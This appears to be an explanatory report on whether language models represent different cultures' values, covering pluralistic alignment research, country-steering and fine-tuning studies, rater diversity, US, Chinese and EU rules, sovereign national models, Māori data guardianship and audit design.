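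With records of how people wrote each text, researchers could distinguish a model's words from a writer's own. Thejaswi and colleagues call for studies that follow writers over time with fixed, updated and personalized assistance. If participants also wrote or spoke regularly without help, researchers could estimate how much the participants' own habits had changed. They would also need to know what else the participants read and whom they worked with, because a new editor, for example, can change someone's style.

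To show that shared knowledge has changed, researchers would need to measure more than word use. Every few years, they could ask children to sort animals, as in the studies of Menominee and European-American children, or ask Luo speakers whether *nger yec* and depression are the same illness. If answers converged faster where people used models more, including among people who didn't use them, that would be much stronger evidence of a change in collective representations than counts of words like "delve".

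## Proposals to make models represent more cultures

When cultures disagree about a question, a model that gives everyone the same answer will suit some of them better than others. Pluralistic alignment means designing models to represent several legitimate viewpoints instead of one average. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that training on raters' preferences normally fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement among raters as noise.

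### Three ways to represent disagreement

Suppose a man asks a language model whether his mother, who can no longer live alone, should move in with him or into a care home. In his country, 70 percent of people think children should take a parent in, and 30 percent prefer professional care. Sorensen and colleagues define three forms of pluralism, and each would give him a different kind of response.

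Under Overton pluralism, a model gives all the reasonable answers to a question at once. A man asking how to care for his mother would read the case for family care, the case for a care home, and perhaps the view that his mother should decide. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time.

Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. If the man asked for a Confucian view, the model would reason from a child's duty to his parents and not return to its usual advice.

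Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does:

*P*(answer | question, model) = *P*(answer | question, population)

Of every 100 people who asked, it would advise about 70 to take their mother in and the rest to choose a care home. This would keep the majority view from becoming the only one in circulation, but each person would still read a single view, picked by chance. This form is better suited to tasks such as testing a survey on simulated respondents.

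Overton pluralism suits requests for advice better, and chatbots may already partly achieve it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports an argument that their long answers typically include a few perspectives. In a system called Modular Pluralism, one model merges replies from several others, each trained for a particular community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to produce a range of perspectives by itself.

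Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable enough for a model to include. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers and setting a minimum level of support. With a minimum of 5 percent, the model's answer would leave out a view that 3 percent of the population holds.

### Telling a model the user's country

The easiest way to steer a model is to name a country in the prompt, which brought most of the older GPT models' answers closer to national surveys in Tao and colleagues' study. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of doing this on four newer models, using 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 countries, with prompts in a language of each country. In some prompts, the language was the only hint of the country. Others included the statement "I am from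 Jordan", an instruction to answer as if the model were from Jordan, or a question about how someone from Jordan would answer.

The researchers measured how far each answer was from the country's survey responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

gain = distance of the model's ordinary English answer − distance of the new answer

| Model | Language only | User says where she is from | Model answers as a person from there | Model predicts a person from there |
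|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, but GPT-5.4's distance only fell from 0.343 to 0.270. The models gave one answer to each prompt, which can't exactly match a divided country. Daryani and colleagues found much larger improvements when they asked for estimated shares instead.

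The gains are small in the second column of results, which is closest to ordinary use. The models evidently contain more information about Jordanians than they use when a Jordanian asks them something. That isn't clearly a fault, since a woman who mentions her country hasn't asked the model to agree with her compatriots. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether the model should agree with them.

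Prompts helped most with religion and much less with trust in institutions and with democracy. GPT-5.4 predicted too much institutional trust in India and failed to predict the high level in China. Prompts also helped little for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's predictions for all three were worse than its ordinary answers. Steering by country therefore works best for large, well-known contrasts and may help little with finer distinctions.

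### Training a model on a country's values

Developers can also fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, so that users don't have to explain where they live. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) did this for Sri Lanka in *LKValues*. In an online survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English, they asked 205 volunteers about 51 candidate values and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed, including hospitality, modesty and non-violence. They used GPT-5-Mini to turn Sri Lankan news reports into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of how it supports one of the values, and Google Translate to produce the Sinhala versions. They then trained three small models on most of these scenarios, plus 50,000 general examples in Sinhala.

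They then tested the models on 1,000 items in both languages, asking which of two statements was justifiable, or whether both or neither were. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from 61 to 86 percent accuracy overall, and from 49 to 80 percent in Sinhala. But Aya-Expanse-8B fell from 73 to 57 percent after the same kind of training. A larger model without this training, Gemma 4 31B, scored 95 percent.

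Some of the Qwen model's gain came from following instructions better, as training raised the share of its replies in the required form from 82 to 100 percent. The researchers compared the trained models with the originals, not with versions trained only on the general Sinhala examples, so the gain can't be attributed to learning Sri Lankan values alone. Telling models that the items concerned Sri Lanka made little difference, which suggests that many items tested moral judgements that people elsewhere would share.

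The 50 percent rule can exclude a value that every member of a minority holds, and the accuracy figures don't reflect this. Suppose a minority makes up a fifth of a country, and all its members hold a value that only 30 percent of other people share. Total support is 44 percent, so the rule excludes the value. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that their training data contain no Tamil, although Tamil speakers took part in the survey.

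Fine-tuning on survey answers from several countries can reduce the differences between a model's answers for people from those countries. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on the survey answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries. The models then answered 31 questions as other respondents, using prompts that gave each person's country, age, sex, education and class. Training brought the models' answers closer to those of the real respondents, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but also made them nearly the same for everyone. On a measure of how much answers differ between people from different countries, real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards.

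Another result suggests that differences within countries, which that measure doesn't cover, shrank too. Real respondents used an average of 3.61 options per question, while the models trained on all 14 countries used between 1.06 and 1.65. A model that hardly ever uses a second option must give almost the same answers for young and old Nigerians, or for devout and secular ones.

A model can match individual people's answers more often while losing the variety among them. Suppose 60 percent of a group say yes and 40 percent say no, and the model can't tell who is who. If it says yes at random 60 percent of the time, it matches 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent, of them on average. If it always says yes, it matches 60 percent but never gives the minority's answer. Comparing whole distributions of answers, as Sorensen and colleagues recommend, would reveal this loss.

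The trained models didn't always copy the majority. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of people chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models always chose "do not trust very much", which matched people less well than the majority's answer would have. The study tested one training method and models with at most 9 billion parameters, so larger models may keep more variety.

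Improving the fit for one population can also worsen it for another. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained the Polish model Bielik on the most common survey answers of five groups of Americans, leaving out all questions about religion. They then asked it how important God is in life. The distance between its answers and these Americans' real answers fell by 17 percent on average, but the distance for Chinese groups rose by 50 percent, because the training had made the model's answers more religious for everyone. The five groups that the model represented worst were all American before training and all older Chinese people afterwards. The average change across all groups outside the training data was not statistically significant, since improvements for Slovaks partly offset the worse fit for other groups.

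This result came from a single survey question, and a second model, Qwen3-4B, got worse even for most of the Chinese groups it was trained to represent. Developers can limit such side effects by training a separate add-on for each population. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe OpinionGPT, a project that did this for eleven perspectives and let users choose among them.

### Who supplies the feedback

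Developers could collect ratings from a wider range of people from the start, instead of adding a country's survey answers afterwards. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from many places, including samples that resemble the populations of Britain and the United States. It links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can see which people disagree instead of averaging their ratings.

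However, raters can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that mentions their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, raters who want a religious reply cannot express that preference through their choice.

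To find out how common the problem is, the researchers showed everyday requests to 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with replies written to express different values. People's choices varied widely in every country. The English replies of 21 models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side of the cultural map, and covered only 41 percent of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies independently, the set included a traditional one just 15 percent of the time on average. A reply that a model gives 4 percent of the time would turn up about that often:

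1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15

Asking one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60 percent. Standard training methods had struggled to learn traditional preferences from PRISM's replies, but did better with these more varied ones. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used the technique to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Its candidate replies are better than those in earlier datasets, but none of the five countries it covers is in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia.

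In collective constitution exercises, members of the public supply principles instead of ratings, and developers train a model to follow those principles. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which a model trained on publicly sourced principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed within 0.1 percent of the unmodified model's, which is good evidence that public principles needn't make a model less capable.

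Developers have used public input to train an experimental model, and Meta has published the input it collected for others to use. Neither step obliges a company to follow the public's choices in its next product. The company also decides whom to ask and how to combine conflicting answers, which matters as much as how many people take part.

### From bias mitigation to bias negotiation

Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, object to bias mitigation, the goal most of this work shares. They argue that trying to reduce measured differences in how a model treats groups makes ignoring identity the safest policy for a developer, even where identity matters. For example, gender affects how children express distress and how readily adults refer them for an autism or ADHD assessment. A model that disregards gender may repeat mistakes clinicians have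 made for decades.

In bias negotiation, the model would judge case by case whether identity is relevant, how strong the evidence is, and whether mentioning identity or leaving it out would do more harm. It could then ask a question, state its uncertainty, set identity aside and say why, or change its answer when the user objects. Requests for computer code would rarely need any of this, but with the man and his mother, the model might first ask what she wants and what his family expects, rather than guess from his name.

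The evidence so far is mostly about whether models have the necessary knowledge, rather than whether they would use it well. Dunivin and colleagues had GPT-4o guess the gender of people who had written angry reviews of doctors. It guessed correctly 53 percent of the time with an ordinary prompt and 62 percent when told to consider emotion and style. They take this as a sign that the model has usable knowledge of how men and women express themselves. But it still attributed 62 percent of the men's reviews to women, which is a reason not to act on such guesses.

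They also interviewed five chatbots in November 2024. One, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, suggested asking about religious and other dietary restrictions before offering a recipe. That is sensible, but a chatbot may not follow the good practice it describes, and the researchers found that the models applied their principles inconsistently. The researchers propose trials that would compare an ordinary assistant with one designed to negotiate in real workplaces, which would be a much better test.

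### A majority that would deny a minority's rights

Suppose a landlord wants help writing a letter that rejects a family because of their religion, in a country where 70 percent of people think landlords may do this. A model that matched the population would help him 70 percent of the time, and one steered to the national view would probably always help. An Overton model might present the refusal as one acceptable option, because Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if "significant swaths of the population would agree". They let developers add restrictions, for instance for safety, but then only the restriction would protect the family.

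Public participation doesn't solve this, since a majority could vote for a principle that favours the landlord. Bias negotiation does better in one respect, because the model considers people outside the conversation and how much power the user has over them. But Dunivin and colleagues accept that negotiation needs an explicit moral position, which somebody has to choose.

Whoever chooses should distinguish describing a view from helping someone act on it, because representing a culture accurately requires only describing its views. For example, a model can tell a researcher that 70 percent of the country would side with the landlord and still refuse to write the landlord's letter.

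### A user whom the model places in the wrong culture

A woman in Amman who has left her religion might ask a model in Arabic how to celebrate her daughter's birth. If the model adjusts its advice to what most Jordanians say in surveys, it will probably suggest a religious ceremony. Country prompts moved models' answers towards national averages most successfully on religion, so people who differ from the average could get the worst advice on that topic.

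A fuller profile might not help much. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research by Hu and Collier in which traits such as age, gender and education explained less than 10 percent of the variation in people's judgements on most of the subjective tasks studied. This suggests that people with the same profile often disagree, though the tasks involved labelling text, so the figure is only a rough guide to values.

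In bias negotiation, the model would ask the user about her identity, or state its assumption and invite a correction. But few people want to answer questions about their identity before every email, and in some places it is dangerous to admit having no religion. Offering both a religious and a secular celebration would serve the user without making her disclose anything. Neither remedy works when an employer uses a model to sort applications, because the applicants aren't there to correct the model.

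### A factual claim presented as a value

Suppose 40 percent of people in a region believe that a vaccine causes infertility, although good studies have shown that it doesn't. A user tells a model to respect local values and confirm the claim. The model could present several views on whether schools should require the vaccine, since that is partly a question of values. But whether the vaccine causes infertility is a question of fact, and a model that matched the population's answers would give 40 of every 100 people a false answer.

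Sorensen and colleagues try to prevent this by separating correct answers from merely reasonable ones. But they count an answer as correct if people can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority agrees with it, and such a majority can be wrong. They also warn of false balance, and suggest that a model state the support for each answer or its certainty. These would differ for the vaccine claim, which has plenty of support but no good evidence, and a nurse planning a vaccination campaign in the region needs to know both.

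## Laws, public models and international rules

China requires public chatbots to uphold "Core Socialist Values". The United States has told its federal agencies to buy only language models free of hidden ideological judgements, and the European Union makes developers publish a summary of their training data. Such rules can protect the representation of several groups' concepts and values, or they can make one view official, depending largely on who judges the models' answers and how.

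### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Truth-seeking means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means developers don't intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless users ask for those judgements or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet this last condition by disclosing the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to other customers.

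One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Such pictures are historically wrong, so a rule about truthfulness is enough to deal with them. But the order also treats some concepts, including unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, as part of an ideology of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Scholars disagree about how much these concepts explain, but some Americans use them to make sense of their own lives, as Carmita Wood could have used the concept of sexual harassment. The order sets an official view in this respect, because it gives vendors a commercial reason to keep such concepts out of the answer if an official asks a government chatbot why two neighbourhoods differ in wealth.

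That view can change with an election. President Biden's order on AI stressed protection against unlawful discrimination, according to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*. Trump regards that focus as the ideological bias he wants to remove.

The neutrality principle also applies only to judgements that developers encode intentionally. Probably nobody planned for GPT-4o to suggest Christmas to Indian writers, so the principle would not apply. But a developer who trained the model to suggest Diwali as well would be making a deliberate change, and an agency could ask whether it was ideological. The order may therefore make it safer for a vendor to leave an accidental bias in place than to try to correct it.

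In December 2025, the White House budget director issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which gives agencies guidance on implementing the order. It restates the neutrality principle without the order's words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and testing, user guides and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, results of bias tests, and any changes a developer made to satisfy a foreign government, such as adjusting its model's answers about Taiwan for Beijing.

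Vought set no pass mark. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and, under the order, charge the vendor for removing the model. The guidance is in force until December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The policy researcher Hickok (2026) objected that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, struggled to turn the principles into contract terms. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems complied. The June draft dropped that phrase and required contractors to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking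 to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* by the law firm Wiley.

The final clause omits most of the wording on unbiased AI. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, though the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, thinks the changes show how unworkable the original requirement was.

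The Pentagon has kept more of the original language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates from 20 October 2026 for writing both principles into contracts. Each branch can adapt the templates to its own purchases. The same chatbot could therefore meet the requirements of one part of the government but not another.

### China's values test

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to generative AI services open to the public in mainland China, whoever buys them. Providers must uphold socialist values and prevent content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. They must also prevent discrimination by ethnicity, faith, region, sex and other traits, and increase the diversity of their training data. Services that can influence public opinion must pass a security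 assessment and file details of their algorithms. Regulators can inspect the sources of training data and the rules that annotators follow, and can act against foreign services that don't comply.

The national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), in force since November 2025, describes how to test compliance with these duties. It lists 31 risks, including eight breaches of socialist values and nine forms of discrimination. Each provider assembles at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must contain none of the risks.

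Testers also check the model's refusals by drawing at least 300 questions that it should refuse and 300 that it should answer. It must refuse at least 285 of the first group and no more than 15 of the second. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. A provider's chatbot therefore has to answer questions about the political system without harming the national image, and can't simply decline to discuss it.

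The standard can work against minority views even where politics isn't involved. Providers must bring outputs closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". This makes little difference to chemistry, but on marriage or religion it favours the majority view. Providers must also reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". If 6 percent of the posts on a Uyghur forum touched on matters that officials call separatist, a provider would have to discard the whole forum, including the posts about recipes, weddings and poetry.

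Outsiders can't easily judge how regulators enforce these rules. In late 2025 regulators announced 73 newly filed services and 35 newly registered ones, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. The American research centre that translated the standard is unsure how far regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies release new models so quickly. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a campaign removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content, and that the companies behind chatbots such as Doubao and Qwen tightened their review of training data and answers. The campaign targeted false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors, so the total doesn't show how often chatbots broke the rules on values.

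China's rules set an official view of politics and history more openly than any American document does. Their ban on ethnic discrimination can protect Uyghurs from insults, but it doesn't protect a Uyghur account of Xinjiang's past that the state rejects.

### What European law covers

The binding rules in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, cover discrimination and disclosure, but don't list values for chatbots to express. The Act's preamble includes cultural diversity among the aims of trustworthy AI, but it isn't binding. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. They must also consider where the system will be used, which could help applicants whose dialect a model scores unfairly. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission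 proposed postponing many of them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems used in hiring.

Developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, with a later deadline for models already on the market. The European Commission's template asks for the languages in the data and the largest websites they collected text from. A reader could learn from the summary that a model's training data included some Hausa, but not necessarily how much, or how raters had judged answers about Nigerian families.

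The July 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds little about culture. Developers of the most powerful models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Early drafts also included large-scale discrimination. Under the final text, a developer would examine cultural bias only after identifying it as a further risk to fundamental rights or society.

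| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models that federal agencies buy | Services open to the public | Models and systems on the EU market |
| Main requirement | Truthfulness and no hidden, deliberate ideology | Socialist values and no discrimination | Training summaries, and bias checks for high-risk uses |
| Who judges | The agency buying the model | State regulators | The Commission and national authorities |
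| Main check | Vendors' documents and users' reports | Question banks, filings and inspections | Published summaries and technical documents |

A model could satisfy the European rules on discrimination and still write every eulogy from an American point of view, because an outlook counts as discrimination only if it harms a legally protected group. The Act lets developers decide whether to represent many cultures.

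### UNESCO's recommendation and convention

In November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It comes closer to the subject of collective representations than the American, Chinese and European rules do, because it covers effects on a whole society, which those rules mostly leave out. Its chapter on culture encourages governments to examine how translation programs and voice assistants affect human language, including whether endangered languages and local dialects fall out of use. The recommendation isn't binding. UNESCO offers governments a method for assessing how ready they are to apply it, but they decide whether to use the method and what to do with the results.

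In 2025 an independent expert group reported to UNESCO on AI and culture, around the time culture ministers met in Barcelona. Its advice isn't binding. A treaty could bind the countries that join it, and UNESCO already has a related one, the 2005 Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions. It recognizes each country's right to support its own films, books and music, for example with subsidies. The parties adopted guidelines for applying it online in 2017, before chatbots came into wide use.

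Artists' organizations and some governments have called for a protocol on digital culture to be added to the UNESCO convention, which could cover AI. The parties did not adopt one at their regular meeting in June 2025. A protocol could require the countries that ratify it to support training data in small languages, but it would not bind any others. The United States never joined the convention and is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, so a protocol would affect American developers only through the laws of countries where they sell their models.

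### Countries that build their own models

A government that can't change foreign models can fund an alternative. Countries and regions build or fund "sovereign models" to depend less on foreign developers. Four projects show how much that independence can vary.

Switzerland has gone furthest in opening its model to inspection. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Anyone can download the model and examine how its developers assembled the training data. They trained it from scratch on a publicly funded supercomputer, using 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. About 40 percent of the data is in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh. In the developers' tests, the larger version translated between German and Romansh better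 than Meta's Llama 3.3, but this doesn't show that Apertus writes about family life as Romansh speakers would.

Apertus's developers also had to choose its values. They wrote a charter based on Swiss constitutional ideas, including neutrality and consensus, and used it in post-training to score answers on controversial subjects. Many Swiss people might endorse such a charter, but it is still a single text representing a country with four national languages and sharp political differences. Apertus has an advantage over a commercial chatbot because Swiss critics can read the charter and train another version of the model without it.

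Singapore began its SEA-LION project in 2023 as part of a 70 million Singapore dollar national programme. AI Singapore, which runs the project, trained the first versions from scratch and reported that 13 percent of their training data came from Southeast Asian languages, compared with 0.5 percent for Llama 2. It built later versions by further training models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat built their Sahabat-AI models on SEA-LION, which is some evidence of use.

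Starting from a foreign model saves a great deal of money, but it limits how much the local text can change. For one version, AI Singapore added about 200 billion tokens to a Llama model that Meta had trained on roughly 15 trillion. The regional text was

0.2 / (15 + 0.2) ≈ 1.3 percent

of the total. Text that a model sees late in training can have more effect than its share suggests, so this figure doesn't measure how Southeast Asian the answers are. Still, the base model's defaults may survive where the new text doesn't contradict them. If Meta changed its licence or stopped releasing models, AI Singapore could keep the versions it had but would need another base for the next one. It has already shown that it can switch between suppliers.

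Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence presented Latam-GPT in February 2026, after coordinating its development with dozens of institutions across Latin America. It is also based on a Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, to which the developers added regional text, mostly in Spanish and Portuguese. The reported budget was about 550,000 US dollars, including money from the Chilean centre and a regional development bank. That is less than a tenth of a cent for each of the region's roughly 660 million people. The project addresses a gap in training datasets, which contain very little South American material. But its budget can't pay for many raters from the region's villages and Indigenous communities, whose judgements may matter more for the model's default answers than another terabyte of text.

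India has spent more to avoid building on a foreign model. In April 2025 the government chose the company Sarvam AI to build a model from scratch and promised it access to about 4,000 advanced chips. The following month Sarvam released Sarvam-M, based on a model from the French company Mistral, and critics noted how few people downloaded it in the first days. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because one download can serve a bank with millions of customers, but they do show that paying for a model doesn't guarantee that people will want it. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models it had trained from scratch.

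*Computational Orientalism* reported that models developed in India don't necessarily reflect Indian values. In the Sri Lankan study, a larger foreign model did better than the locally trained ones. A government that wants good answers in Sinhala or Hindi might get more for its money by paying native speakers to write tests and example answers, then giving these to every developer.

A national model can also neglect people within the nation. India's constitution officially recognizes 22 languages, while the 2011 census recorded 121 with at least 10,000 speakers. If a developer supports only the 22, speakers of the other 99 may have to use Hindi or English. An Indian model that defaults to Hindi could displace their local words just as an American model that defaults to English could. The Swiss developers' work on Romansh shows that a national project can serve a small language, but Romansh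 has official status and the support of a wealthy state.

Where a government faces little opposition, the most serious objection to public models is that the state could control the views they express. A ministry that pays for a model could ask for favourable answers about its policies, and pupils might be given those answers in school as neutral facts. State media already enters commercial models' training data, but with a public model the state would control post-training too. Publishing the data and training rules would let outsiders detect this influence, though people in a country without a free press could have trouble telling others about it.

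### A Māori radio station and its recordings

Communities can also control data without building a general-purpose chatbot. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, had decades of recordings of native speakers. In 2018 it asked people to read sentences aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and about 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to develop speech recognition software, which it says transcribes the language with 92 percent accuracy.

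Te Hiku didn't release the recordings under an ordinary open licence. It reasoned that large companies would have the computers to profit from them, while the families who had made the recordings would pay for the resulting products. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori concept of guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the data on behalf of the people it came from, and others may use it only with permission and for purposes that benefit Māori.

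This arrangement protects how stories are used as well as how accurately they are transcribed. A foreign company could learn to transcribe a story perfectly and then use it in ways its tellers would reject. With Te Hiku, speakers know whom to ask and can complain to people who live among them, which users of a commercial model usually can't do. Somebody still has to decide what benefits Māori, and Māori don't all agree, so a guardian needs rules for hearing those who object.

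The licence can't protect material already on the web. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition program it released in 2022, on more than 1,000 hours of audio in te reo Māori, and people at Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked the community. The method also suits speech recognition better than chatbots. At 150 words a minute, 300 hours of speech contain about 2.7 million words. That can be enough to train a good speech recognizer, but leading language models learn from trillions of tokens. A small community that wants a chatbot will usually have to adapt someone else's model, and can use control over its data to negotiate the terms.

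### Audits, disclosure and monitoring

China's standard shows that a regulator can define a question bank, a random sample and a pass mark for something as vague as values. An auditor could use the same methods to check whether a model represents different communities. The auditor could ask people in many communities for ordinary requests they would make, such as for a eulogy, a bedtime story or advice, remove any mention of a country, and have readers from each community judge whether the model's answers suited them.

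A single pass mark would be a mistake. Suppose 90 percent of users belong to a majority and 10 percent to a minority, and the answers suit 95 percent of the majority but only 45 percent of the minority. The overall rate is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90

The model would pass a 90 percent test while failing more than half of the minority. Auditors would need to publish a result for each group and recruit enough people from small groups to make those results reliable. They should also vary the wording and keep some questions secret, since developers could otherwise train models to pass. Hickok's objection to self-evaluation also applies here, because a company that writes its own questions can leave out those its model answers badly.

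Better disclosure would help auditors find the cause of a poor result. Developers could publish the share of text from each language and country, the guidelines they gave raters, and where those raters lived. The European summaries cover part of the first item. Vought's longer list includes system prompts and post-training, but vendors give those documents to an agency, so the public may never see them. Publishing rating guidelines would cost little and reveal no personal information, though companies may regard them as trade secrets.

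Audits and disclosure concern models, so they can't show whether societies are changing. To find out, a statistical office or group of universities could run long-term studies of shared concepts and of the language people use without a model's help, and include speakers of small languages. Researchers would also need to know how often each person used a model and for what. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers access to some data from very large online platforms, and a similar right for chatbots could supply those records for people who agreed to take part.

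Such a study would collect what people think about family, religion and the state. A government that punishes dissent could use it to find dissenters, so independent researchers should run it and keep names separate from answers.
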